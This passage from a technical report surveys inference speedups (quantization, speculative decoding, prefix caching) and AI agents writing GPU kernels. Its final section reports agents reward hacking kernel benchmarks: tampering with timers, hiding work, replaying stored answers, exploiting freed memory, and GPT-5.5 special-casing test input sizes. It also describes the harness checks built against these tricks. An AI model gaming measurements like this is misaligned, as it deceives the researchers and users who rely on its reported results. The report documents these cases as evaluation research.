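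A steady final score can also hide a large change in behaviour. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks, with 456 attempts for each model and precision. On telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference within the noise. Yet the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent usually recovered. With a limit of two, the 4-bit version would have scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit version. At 8 bits the error rate didn't rise. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made this mistake at 16 bits and made it barely more often at 4 bits.

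These extra errors also cancel some of quantization's speedup. The 4-bit Gemma made 9.4 tool calls per task instead of 7.3. Mehboob and colleagues found a similar change in a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At 16 bits, it solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it at least once. With AWQ's 4-bit weights, it solved none without running its code and 25 after running it at least once.

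Mehboob and colleagues detected no significant loss of accuracy in any of their coding agents, but their test could easily have missed one. The largest model solved 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and 10.7% with AWQ, a relative drop of nearly a quarter that still wasn't significant. Small tests can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on up to twenty tasks in which a tool temporarily failed. Depending on the prompt, the 8-bit version's recovery rate ranged from 50 percentage points below the 4-bit version's to 35 points above it.

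Together, the studies suggest that quantizing to 8 bits barely reduces accuracy and that 4-bit weights are usually acceptable for a large model. Whether 4-bit weights are acceptable for a particular agent depends on mistakes that a short test may not reveal.

### Speculative decoding: more tokens per pass

When the main model checks a draft model's guesses, the chip reads the weights once for all of them, so the pass needs little more memory traffic than producing a single token. The engine keeps the guesses before the first rejected one and adds one token from the main model, so every pass yields at least one token.

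Suppose the main model accepts each guess with probability *a*, regardless of the others. The first guess survives with probability *a*, the first two with probability *a*², and so on. With *k* guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a),

as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) show in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this comes to 3.36 tokens. Longer drafts help less and less, because even an endless draft would yield only 1 ÷ (1 − a) tokens, or 5 in this case. At an acceptance rate of 0.5 the ceiling is 2. Epoch AI estimates typical rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models.

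The draft model takes time too. If it drafts *k* tokens per main pass, and each draft pass takes a fraction *c* of the time of a main pass, the speedup is the number of tokens produced per main pass divided by 1 + *kc*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured *c* at about 12.5% when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for a 70-billion one, so 3.36 tokens per main pass give a speedup of 2.2. They estimated 37.5% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafting for an 8-billion one, which reduces the speedup to 1.3. Methods that copy drafts from earlier text, or that add a small prediction layer to the main model, avoid most of this drafting time.

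Exact speculative decoding doesn't change the probabilities of the main model's outputs. Suppose the draft model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the main model gives each 0.5. The draft model proposes "yes" too often, so the engine accepts it with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.7 and outputs it half the time. The engine always accepts "no", which the draft model proposes 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the engine rejects "yes" and picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated. The only such token here is "no", so its total rises to 50%, matching the main model. The same procedure works for any number of possible tokens and any draft model, so a poor draft model slows generation without reducing output quality.

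Real outputs can still differ because of rounding. Liu and colleagues found that average answer lengths varied between 674 and 737 tokens when they changed only the batch size, without speculative decoding. The guarantee also depends on the acceptance rule. An agent could raise the acceptance rate by loosening that rule, but the server would then produce text with different probabilities from the main model's.

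### Why busy servers gain less

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. With *k* = 4, the main model processes five tokens per user in each pass, of which 1.64 on average are discarded. For the weight multiplications, an H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 295 tokens per pass, or 59 users at five tokens each. Beyond that, each pass takes longer, and at around 200 users the gain disappears. At 295 users, a pass takes five times as long but yields only 3.36 tokens per user, so the server runs at two-thirds of its speed without speculative decoding. These figures leave out the overhead of drafting, which would lower the break-even point.

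Measurements agree that speculative decoding helps less as load rises, but they differ on the load at which it becomes slower than ordinary decoding. In tests by Liu and colleagues on an H100, with an 8-billion-parameter model solving school mathematics problems, the speedup fell from 1.73 with one request to 1.21 with 128. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of more than 2.5 with one request for a coding agent based on Qwen-3-8B, but a slowdown when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *JS²* (2026) reports slowdowns at high load even with a single guessed token, and they began at smaller batches on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, than on an A100.

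Long histories should make speculative decoding useful at larger batches, because one pass reads each user's KV cache once for all five tokens. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier system, MagicDec, that raised throughput in this situation. Agents usually have long histories, so results from short prompts may understate how much speculative decoding helps them.

Better guesses also help. In the coding-agent test, 53% of the tokens guessed by EAGLE-3, a leading method, were wasted, as were 89% of those from a simple method that copies recurring phrases. Wang and colleagues' own method copies only from earlier steps of the same kind, such as reasoning or tool calls. It cut the waste to 26% and stayed faster than ordinary decoding, with speedups of up to 2.02x. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same part of the stack when it experimented on its own draft model.

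### Prefix caching: skipping repeated text

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so reusing the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt doesn't change the answers, apart from rounding. But the match has to be exact from the first token on, so changing a date at the top of a prompt makes the cache unusable for everything after it. *Tessera* (2026) found that text from agents' stored memories often recurs later in a prompt, after new text, so ordinary prefix caching can't reuse it.

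If prefill takes up a share *f* of the running time and the engine finds a share *h* of the prompt tokens in its cache, the speedup is roughly

1 ÷ (1 − f × h).

With *f* = 0.6, a hit rate of 95% gives a speedup of 2.3, and a hit rate of 27% gives 1.2.

Coding agents come close to the favourable case. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Caches supplied 95.7% of the prompt tokens. A typical request had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and a 214-token answer. *TokTier* (2026) reports cached shares of 94.1% for a separate group of users and 94.2% for a public collection of agent runs.

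Cache hit rates are lower for other kinds of work. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 121 million requests to Microsoft's office products. The hit rate was 80% for a research agent, about 50% for both an assistant and a coding agent, and 27% for chat. The coding figure comes from a different way of counting tokens, so it may not contradict the higher rates elsewhere.

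Suppose Qwen-2.5-7B handled Zhu and colleagues' typical request on an H100 as fast as the hardware bound allows. Without a cache, prefill would take 4.76 seconds, more than half of it spent on attention, because the model compares each token with up to 119,000 earlier ones. Generating the answer would take another 1.41 seconds, so prefill would account for 77% of the total. With the cache, prefill would take 0.06 seconds and the whole request 1.47 seconds, a 4.2-fold speedup.

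Most serving engines already cache prefixes, so an agent is more likely to gain by avoiding misses. In Zhu and colleagues' data, misses made the servers reprocess 3.8 times as many tokens as were new. Most misses came after a person paused to read or think and the server discarded the cache. The hit rate was 84.4% for requests that followed a user's message and 97.5% for those that followed a tool's result.

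Routing also causes cache misses. In Microsoft's research agent, consecutive requests to one model reused 89% of the prompt when they reached the same group of servers, but only 29% when they reached a different group in the same region. A session used 4.5 groups on average. An agent that can edit the routing rules could probably recover much of this loss without writing a kernel.

### When the cache fills the memory

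Every stored history takes up memory that other users need. The 119,000 tokens in the example take 6.8 GB. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 134 GB for agents' reusable histories in a larger model, GLM-4.7. Arya and colleagues estimate that keeping every active session of Microsoft's research agent in GPU memory would take 501.8 TB, the capacity of about 6,300 H100s. The model would be working on those sessions only 5.6% of the time.

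The simplest remedy is to delete caches that nobody is using. Deleting them after an idle hour would cut the memory requirement by a factor of 3.6, while the share of requests that need their history reprocessed would rise only from 4.07% to 4.53%. Tighter memory limits lead to much more reprocessing. Arya and colleagues simulated the busiest hour with a tenth of the memory needed to keep every cache. When the server discarded the sessions that had been idle longest, 63% of requests needed reprocessing. Even when it knew exactly which sessions would return next, 31% did.

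When the simulated server compressed idle caches to 4 bits per number instead of deleting them, only 13.6% of requests needed reprocessing, fewer than when it deleted caches with perfect foresight. The records contain no text, so the simulation can't show how compression would affect answers. Compressing caches that are in use also speeds up decode, because the chip reads them at every step.

A server can also move idle caches to ordinary memory or disks (offloading). This loses no data, but loading a cache back takes time. In the example, reprocessing the history takes about 4.7 seconds, so loading the cache is faster if the connection delivers more than about 1.5 GB per second to that user. When many sessions resume at once, they share the connection, and it can become the bottleneck. *DualPath* (2026), which addresses this problem, describes one test system with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory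 per machine. On fixed hardware, an agent can use only the memory and disks already installed.

### Why the gains don't simply multiply

Each method speeds up a different part of a request, so its effect depends on what the others have left. These are the bounds for the same request, with one user, 4-bit weights in the quantized cases, and 3.36 tokens per pass with free drafts in the speculative ones:

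| Methods | Prefill | Decode | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.76 s | 1.41 s | 6.17 s | 1.0 |
| Quantization | 4.76 s | 0.68 s | 5.44 s | 1.1 |
| Speculative decoding | 4.76 s | 0.42 s | 5.18 s | 1.2 |
| Prefix caching | 0.06 s | 1.41 s | 1.47 s | 4.2 |
| All three | 0.06 s | 0.20 s | 0.26 s | 24 |

Combining quantization, speculative decoding and caching gives a much larger speedup than the product of their separate speedups, which is less than 6x. This is because quantization and speculative decoding add little speed until caching has removed most of the prefill.

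On a busy server, the methods can compete for the same spare arithmetic capacity. For the weight multiplications alone, with 64 users on an H100, four-bit weights give a speedup of 4.0 times and speculative decoding gives 3.1 times. Combining them also gives 3.1 times, less than quantization alone, because checking five tokens per user already keeps the arithmetic units fully busy. Splitting long prefills into chunks that run alongside decode uses the same spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size on a Kimi K2.6 server but raises total throughput by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster.

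An agent working for a large AI company will probably find all of these methods already in use. Epoch AI thinks that most major providers use speculative decoding, and its Kimi estimates assume 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. The agent can't get the 24-fold gain again, but small flaws matter more on a fast server. If the request in the table had the coding agents' average cache hit rate of 95.7%, prefill would take 0.33 seconds instead of 0.06. Removing the avoidable misses would make the request 1.2 times as fast on a server with only caching, and twice as fast on one with all three methods.

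## How much faster are the kernels that AI agents write?

By late 2026, agents could write GPU kernels that ran several times as fast as the PyTorch code they started from. The best agents' kernels ranged from clearly slower to slightly faster than kernels that specialists had tuned by hand for the same chip. Unlike quantization, speculative decoding and caching, rewriting a kernel usually brings the running time closer to the hardware bound without changing the bound itself.

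### The kernel-writing loop

An agent usually starts from a few lines of PyTorch that define the operation. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current kernel under a profiler, such as Nvidia's Nsight Compute, to find out what slows it down.
2. Propose a change, for example to load the next block of data during the arithmetic on the current one.
3. Write the code.
4. Compile it and fix any errors.
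5. Run it on many random inputs and compare the results with PyTorch's.
6. Time it on the target chip.
7. Keep the new version if it's correct and faster, and otherwise discard it.

Human engineers go through much the same cycle, which typically takes them days or weeks, according to PyTorch's *KernelAgent*. On Nvidia GPUs, agents mostly write in CUDA, an extension of C++ that gives detailed control over the hardware, or in Triton, a Python-based language whose compiler handles many of the hardware details.

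*Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) records how one kernel developed. The kernel performs a convolution, an operation common in image models. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds to do the same convolution on an L40S GPU.

| Round | Change | Time | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First CUDA version | 7.02 ms | 0.20 |
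| 1 | Read fixed inputs through a special cache | 7.54 ms | 0.19 |
| 2 | Turn the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication | 3.46 ms | 0.41 |
| 3 | Load data during the arithmetic | 3.67 ms | 0.39 |
| 4 | Start again from an earlier matrix-multiplication kernel | 3.46 ms | 0.41 |
| 5 | Calculate one set of array positions once and reuse it | 1.91 ms | 0.75 |
| 6 | Do the same for a second set | 1.37 ms | 1.04 |

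The changes in rounds 1 and 3 made the kernel slower. In round 4, the researchers wrote the idea themselves and supplied a kernel that the system had generated earlier. The best convolution kernel eventually ran 1.80 times as fast as PyTorch's. Some of that speedup comes from lower precision, because PyTorch calculated in 32 bits, while the test tolerated errors of up to 0.01, which left room for faster 16-bit arithmetic.

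### From KernelBench to the MLSys contest

The convolution is one of the problems in KernelBench, which came out in December 2024. KernelBench's three main levels contain 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. The benchmark counts how many of a model's kernels are correct and beat plain PyTorch by a given factor. In the first results, the average speedup was only 1.05, even with the best kernel from any of the tested models on each problem.

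Much of this weakness came from the way researchers had used the models. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, an early-2025 study from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran three models from the original test in a loop with up to 300 attempts per problem. Their combined average speedup rose to 1.81, and adding OpenAI's newer o3-mini raised it to 2.01. METR counted every failure as a speedup of 1, so these averages couldn't fall below 1.

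Even these modest gains could be worth the money, because optimizing a problem with o3-mini paid for itself, on average, after the kernel had run for 27 hours on an H100. But METR found the agents' kernels less sophisticated than the best open-source ones. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, an attention kernel written by experts, to new constraints.

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues matched or beat PyTorch's expert-written kernels on some operations. Their system used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pursue several ideas in parallel instead of refining a single kernel. Its kernels matched PyTorch's 32-bit matrix multiplication, beat its softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) by 12%, and ran one normalization step 4.8 times as fast. Each kernel had to work for only one input size, whereas PyTorch's have to handle any size.

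By May 2026, a team could win a kernel contest without writing any kernel code. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three prize-winning entries among 245 submissions. The task was to write kernels for newer kinds of attention on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 first wrote a correct Triton version, then translated it to CUDA and repeatedly profiled and edited it.

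For one entry, people told the agents what to work on next, often in a single sentence, and it came second in its category. For the other two, the agents also chose the strategy, and these entries came first and third in theirs. Because the directed and autonomous entries competed in separate categories, the placings don't show which way of working produces faster kernels. Kamahori and colleagues also don't report how much faster their kernels were than existing ones.

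### Scoring kernels against the hardware bound

SOL-ExecBench, the Nvidia benchmark that scores kernels against the hardware bound, contains 235 problems from 124 AI models. A language model extracted 7,400 pieces of code from these models, and Lin and colleagues sampled the final set from those pieces for variety. About a third of the problems involve attention. A fifth come from the backward pass, which models need for training but not for inference.

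"SOL" stands for speed of light, engineers' slang for the fastest time the hardware allows. If *T*b is the baseline's running time, *T*k the new kernel's and *T*SOL the bound, the score is

S = (Tb − TSOL) ÷ ((Tk − TSOL) + (Tb − TSOL)).

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. In an invented example with a bound of 10 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 25 microseconds scores 90 ÷ (15 + 90) = 0.86. It's 4 times as fast as the baseline and has a headroom of 2.5.

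The formula (1 − S) ÷ S converts a score S back to a time by giving the kernel's excess time above the bound as a share of the baseline's excess. In the example, that share is one-sixth, or 15 of the original 90 microseconds.

When Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on the problems, the median score was 0.732, which by the same conversion means that the median kernel removed 63% of the excess time. The baseline was the plain PyTorch code that defines each problem. For the public leaderboard, Lin and colleagues set a harder baseline using the fastest kernels from those same agents, so a kernel that scored 0.732 in their paper would score about 0.5 on the leaderboard.

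The agents' speedups over PyTorch had almost no correlation with the headroom that remained (r = 0.10, on logarithmic scales). A large speedup often means only that the PyTorch version was slow. If that version took 100 times the bound, a kernel could be 10 times as fast and still take 10 times the bound. That kernel would score 0.92 because it removes 91% of the excess time. A high score therefore also doesn't guarantee that a kernel is close to the bound.

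### The leaderboard in November 2026

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon that, on November 11, 2026, led all three leaderboards it had entered. For each problem, a controller agent picks an earlier kernel and a direction to try, and several other agents write new versions in parallel. More than a thousand agents, all based on Claude Opus 5.5, ran at once. They never saw the official scores, and programs outside the model checked each kernel for correctness.

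These are the official results, with the headroom worked out from Nvidia's estimates of how much faster than the baseline a perfect kernel would be:

| Board | Problems | Average score | Average speedup | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Headroom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Fused operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
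| Low-precision kernels | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19 | about 38 | about 4.1 |

The average speedup across all 209 problems was 4.40x. The low-precision kernels have the highest score and the largest speedup, but also the most headroom left, because their baseline was so far from the bound. Kernels at the top of the leaderboard still seem to take two to four times as long as the hardware requires, though some of this headroom may not be real, because simple bounds are too optimistic.

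The speedups also varied widely between problems. The new kernels were at least 10 times as fast as the baseline on 39 problems and less than 1.5 times as fast on 21, including two on which they were slower. On one problem, the new kernel was 1,062 times as fast. If the bound for that problem is correct, the baseline must have taken more than a thousand times as long as necessary.

Qu and colleagues also compared their kernels with code from PyTorch's built-in compiler and got an average speedup of 11.2. The official speedup for the same kernels was 4.47 at the time. The first figure is higher because the compiler's code was about 2.11 times slower than the official baseline, and because Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's, which accounts for another factor of 1.19.

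Agents as a whole can probably do somewhat better than 4.40. Amazon's kernels were the fastest entries on only 89 of the 209 problems, so taking the fastest entry for each problem would give a higher average.

Unlike the simple loop, the search keeps every correct kernel, including slow ones. On one problem, the best kernel so far was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when the controller requested a completely new attention kernel. The first attempt cut the speedup to 1.52, so a loop that discarded every slower version would have discarded it. The next agent found that the code needed more registers (the chip's fastest storage) than the chip had, and raised the speedup to 7.10. A third agent combined the new attention kernel with the best version of the rest and reached 13.97. Descendants of that kernel reached 27.36. About a third of the final kernels descend from one that was at least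 10% slower than the best at the time.

The time it took to test kernels limited progress more than the number of agents did. Early in the run, agents were queuing for GPUs that were busy only 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling on a CPU. Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, after which the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. The first 2% of the tested kernels accounted for 81% of the total gain in score.

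### Ten times faster and still slower than an expert

None of these baselines is the best code that people have written. Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KernelShift*, show how much that matters. They had agents write kernels for Arm processors, which are CPUs rather than GPUs, and compared them with four collections of human-written code. Two are general-purpose libraries, ncnn for neural networks on phones and llama.cpp for running language models on ordinary computers. Arm publishes the other two, a set of example loops and KleidiAI, which contains kernels that its engineers tuned by hand. Each agent could compile, test or inspect its code 40 times. In this table, 1 means as fast as the human-written code:

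| Human-written code | Kernels | Compiler's version of simple code | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn | 23 | 0.23 | 2.74 |
| llama.cpp | 26 | 0.13 | 1.95 |
| Arm's example loops | 24 | 0.47 | 1.56 |
| KleidiAI | 6 | 0.035 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the best agent's kernels ran nearly 20 times as fast as the compiled code they started from, but they were still slower overall than those by Arm's engineers, which ran about 28 times as fast. The agent's version was faster than Arm's for two of the six kernels and slower for the other four.

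Newer instructions don't seem to explain much of the agents' lead over ncnn, even though that library's kernels use older instructions than the agents could use. In a separate test on a newer chip, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well with only the older instructions as with all of them. Unfamiliar instructions can even be a handicap. On an Apple chip with new instructions that operate on whole blocks of a matrix, Huang, Du and colleagues found that agents' kernels were far slower than the experts'.

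On Nvidia's B200, the strongest model has overtaken a set of expert kernels. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, took 26 tasks for which serving engines and specialized libraries already had good kernels. They ran each agent twice, once with only the task and once with written hints about the experts' design, but never with the experts' code. The figures below are average speedups worked out from their scores, for the three models that solved every task:

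| Author of the kernels | Speedup over PyTorch, no hints | Speed relative to experts, no hints | Speed relative to experts, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Human experts | 42 | 1 | – |

Without hints, Claude Opus 4.8's kernels were 25 times as fast as PyTorch but took 1.7 times as long as the experts'. GPT-6 Astra's were 15% faster than the experts'. The agents had an advantage because they knew the exact input sizes of the test and could tailor their kernels to them. The experts' code for each task had to handle all of that task's input sizes and often many others.

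The hints included ideas for changing the calculation. One task comes from Muon, a model-training method that repeatedly updates a large rectangular matrix. The experts instead do most of the updates on smaller square matrices and return to the large one only twice. With such changes, some agents' kernels ran faster than the bound for the original calculation. Their SOL scores then rose above 1 or became negative, so Li and colleagues replaced that score with plain speedups.

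Hints did not clearly help Amazon's agents. When Qu and colleagues made the agents read reference material on kernel writing, the final kernels were about 2% slower on average. The material probably didn't help because it was general, while Li and colleagues described a good design for each task. Amazon's agents also searched for about 23 hours, which gave them more time to find good designs themselves.

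Agents have had more trouble with AMD's GPUs. Mai, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Ave* that existing agent systems based on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote matrix multiplications that took 1.8 to 14.3 times as long as those in AMD's own library. Fast kernels are hard to write partly because they have to rearrange data to suit the chip, which makes it easy to multiply the wrong pairs of numbers. An ordinary test shows that the answer is wrong but not where the mistake is.

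With Ave, the agent labels the numbers in each array with details such as their position and the attention head they belong to, and specifies which labels must match when the kernel combines two numbers. Ave's compiler checks these rules before the kernel runs, so the checks add nothing to its running time. When a check fails, the compiler reports the exact place and the numbers involved. With these checks and a collection of known optimization techniques, the same model reached 89% to 99% of the throughput of the best hand-optimized libraries. The test covered matrix multiplication, attention and mixture-of-experts kernels, which can take up to 90% of the GPU's time during inference.

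For an agent that works on its own inference, these comparisons with experts are more relevant than the speedups over PyTorch, because a well-run serving stack already uses expert kernels for its common operations. An agent that only matches those kernels adds no speed. It can gain more on unusual operations, new chips and particular input sizes, where nobody has yet written a tuned kernel.

### Do agents still need compilers?

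Compilers turn programs into optimized instructions for the chip, and agents can now improve on much of that output. In *KernelOPT*, Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared agents' kernels with the output of PyTorch's built-in compiler. The average speedup was 1.40x on KernelBench's single operations, 1.15x on its sequences of operations and 1.07x on complete models. Only 36 of the 100 single operations improved by more than 3%, but those 36 had an average speedup of 2.54x.

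In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) replaced the optimizing part of Triton's compiler with an agent. The agent reads a Triton kernel and directly writes PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, which Nvidia's software then turns into machine code. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, the agent's kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the compiler's versions, which the researchers had first tuned for each GPU.

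The largest gains came from changes that Triton's compiler doesn't make. The 3.34-fold speedup was on BitDelta, a method that stores some weights as single bits. The agent's code unpacks these bits directly into the form the GPU's matrix units need. On an attention kernel, the agent's code ran 1.37 times as fast as Triton's because each thread handles a complete row of the attention scores.

Ordinary matrix multiplication left much less room for speedups, because Triton already does it very well, but the models have improved at it quickly. With the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97 and GPT-6 Astra 1.00.

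These results have started a debate about whether people should keep building compilers and special languages for kernels. *Retire the Abstractions* (2026) argues that they shouldn't, drawing on the experience of Hazy Research, a Stanford group that has designed such languages. Agents can now nearly automate the kernels that people could already write without them, such as a fast matrix multiplication, but the prompt still has to specify which instructions to use and how to divide the work. Agents can't yet produce a megakernel, which fuses a large part of a model into one kernel, from a single request. But the researchers can now describe the design roughly in a prompt instead of building careful code templates for it.

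The developers of the open-source compiler TVM want to keep compilers but change what they do. In June, Apache TVM (2026) introduced a language that leaves more of the hardware decisions to the programmer or agent than Triton does. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes their fuller argument from November, which is that each attempt by an agent takes time and money, so agents shouldn't have to reinvent the same tools for every kernel. They argue that a shared compiler foundation can provide those tools and check kernels for errors, even if it no longer does the optimizing.

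Ave supports this view, since the same model did much better on AMD's chips with a compiler that could locate mistakes in the model's code. But the AI cloud company Together, which Barber also quotes, found that its agents produced faster code when they could read a serving engine's full source code than when they worked from the compiler's internal description of the program, which couldn't express some optimizations. Reading the source took about 20% of the agents' time. The two findings are compatible if compilers are more useful to agents for checking code than for restricting how it can be written.

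OpenAI has changed Triton in a way that fits this division of labour. The compiler used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a single combined instruction, which rounds slightly differently. According to Barber, OpenAI removed this automatic step and used Codex to write the combined instruction explicitly into its own kernels that relied on it. An agent's edit to a kernel is now less likely to have unintended side effects.

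Checking is also the main weakness of the approach that Costa and colleagues tested. A verifier called Volta can prove that some low-level GPU programs do the intended calculation, apart from rounding. But the agents' code used more than 100 instruction variants that never appeared in the Triton compiler's output, and Volta didn't cover many of the newer ones. When Costa and colleagues limited the agent to instructions that Volta supported, the speed advantage disappeared. They have since extended Volta to newer Nvidia chips but haven't yet proved the extended version reliable.

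## How many of the reported speedups are real?

How many of the reported speedups are real depends heavily on how carefully the benchmark checks them. On SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's checks rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. On KernelBench, the best model's average speedup of 1.43x became a slowdown under a stricter evaluation, mainly because the usual test compares kernels against PyTorch running in a slow mode. Other kernels contain bugs that the tests miss, or are faster only for the input sizes tested.

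### Why a clock reading is easy to fake

In kernel optimization, an agent is scored on how fast its code runs. That code often runs in the same program as the timer and the correctness test, so it can interfere with both. The test harness (the software that runs and scores a submission) also has to run each kernel many times to get a stable timing, so an agent can improve its score by writing code that does the work once and skips it on later runs.

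Lin and colleagues flagged 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions by their own agents:

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the task allowed | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moved work to where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored a correct answer and replayed it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
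| Used a rarer method | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest group of flagged submissions is also the most debatable. Some tasks with 32-bit numbers don't need all 32 bits, so Lin and colleagues accept lower precision if the results stay within a tight tolerance. Without this group, the flagged share falls to 8.1%.

Some of the rest could have started as bugs. One submission used CUDA Graphs to record its work for later replay, but the recording missed the kernel. The submission passed the correctness test because the recording pass had produced the right answer. The timed replays did nothing, so the measured speedup was false whether or not the agent intended it.

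The harness runs each submission in a separate process and tests it several times with new random inputs. Before every timed run, it copies the inputs to a new place in memory so a kernel can't use the address to look up a stored answer. It also checks that the timing functions are unchanged and forces hidden work to finish before the clock stops. A language model reads the source code before anything runs, but some submissions hid ready-made machine code to get around this review. People inspect any kernel that might become a new baseline.

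These defences also rule out some valid optimisations. For example, the harness forbids kernels from using several parallel queues of GPU work, which can be a legitimate way to save time. The 14.5% includes only what the checks caught.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI presented a system that used language models to write and improve kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52, and a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

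Outsiders who ran the kernels got very different results. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found an error in the code and said the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have been a warning.

Sakana admitted within days that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check. In its statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credited an outside user with the discovery, apologized and promised a revised paper. Sakana also tightened its evaluation harness, and the same team later published a benchmark with stricter tests.

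*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a memory loophole that other researchers had found in kernel tests. A harness first runs the PyTorch version to get the correct answer. If it then releases the memory holding that answer, the new kernel may receive the same block with the answer still in it, and can pass without calculating everything. The harness can prevent this by keeping the block reserved until it has compared the two results.

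### Stricter tests for newer models

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, five independent attempts at each KernelBench problem and counted the fastest correct kernel. It also made two changes to the usual test.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues changed the baseline by switching on the GPU's fast matrix units for PyTorch's 32-bit multiplications. PyTorch doesn't use them for these multiplications unless the user changes a setting, although doing so reduces accuracy only slightly. A model that merely calls Nvidia's own library with the units switched on can therefore seem to have written a much faster kernel. The researchers also added hidden tests in which they multiplied the original inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

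With a fairer baseline and hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average. On sequences of operations, the fairer baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they alone lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

These results probably understate what an agent can do, because the models couldn't profile or revise their code. GPT-5.5 also reached a real speedup of 1.63x on sequences of 16-bit operations, for which PyTorch uses the fast units by default.

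The most blatant cheat involved ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The standard test used only positive inputs, so returning them unchanged gave the right answer. GPT-5.5's code did this whenever the input had exactly the size used in the test, for a reported speedup of 374x, and ran an ordinary, correct kernel for any other size. Varying only the input sizes would not have exposed the cheat, but multiplying the inputs by −1 did.

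In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations improved the score the agent could see without improving results on a separate set of tasks. Longer searches seem to make the problem worse, as the share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures are much higher than SOL-ExecBench's 14.5%, partly because they include every gain that failed to carry over, even when a kernel had become too specialized without any cheating. Asking the agent to criticize its own work lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases.

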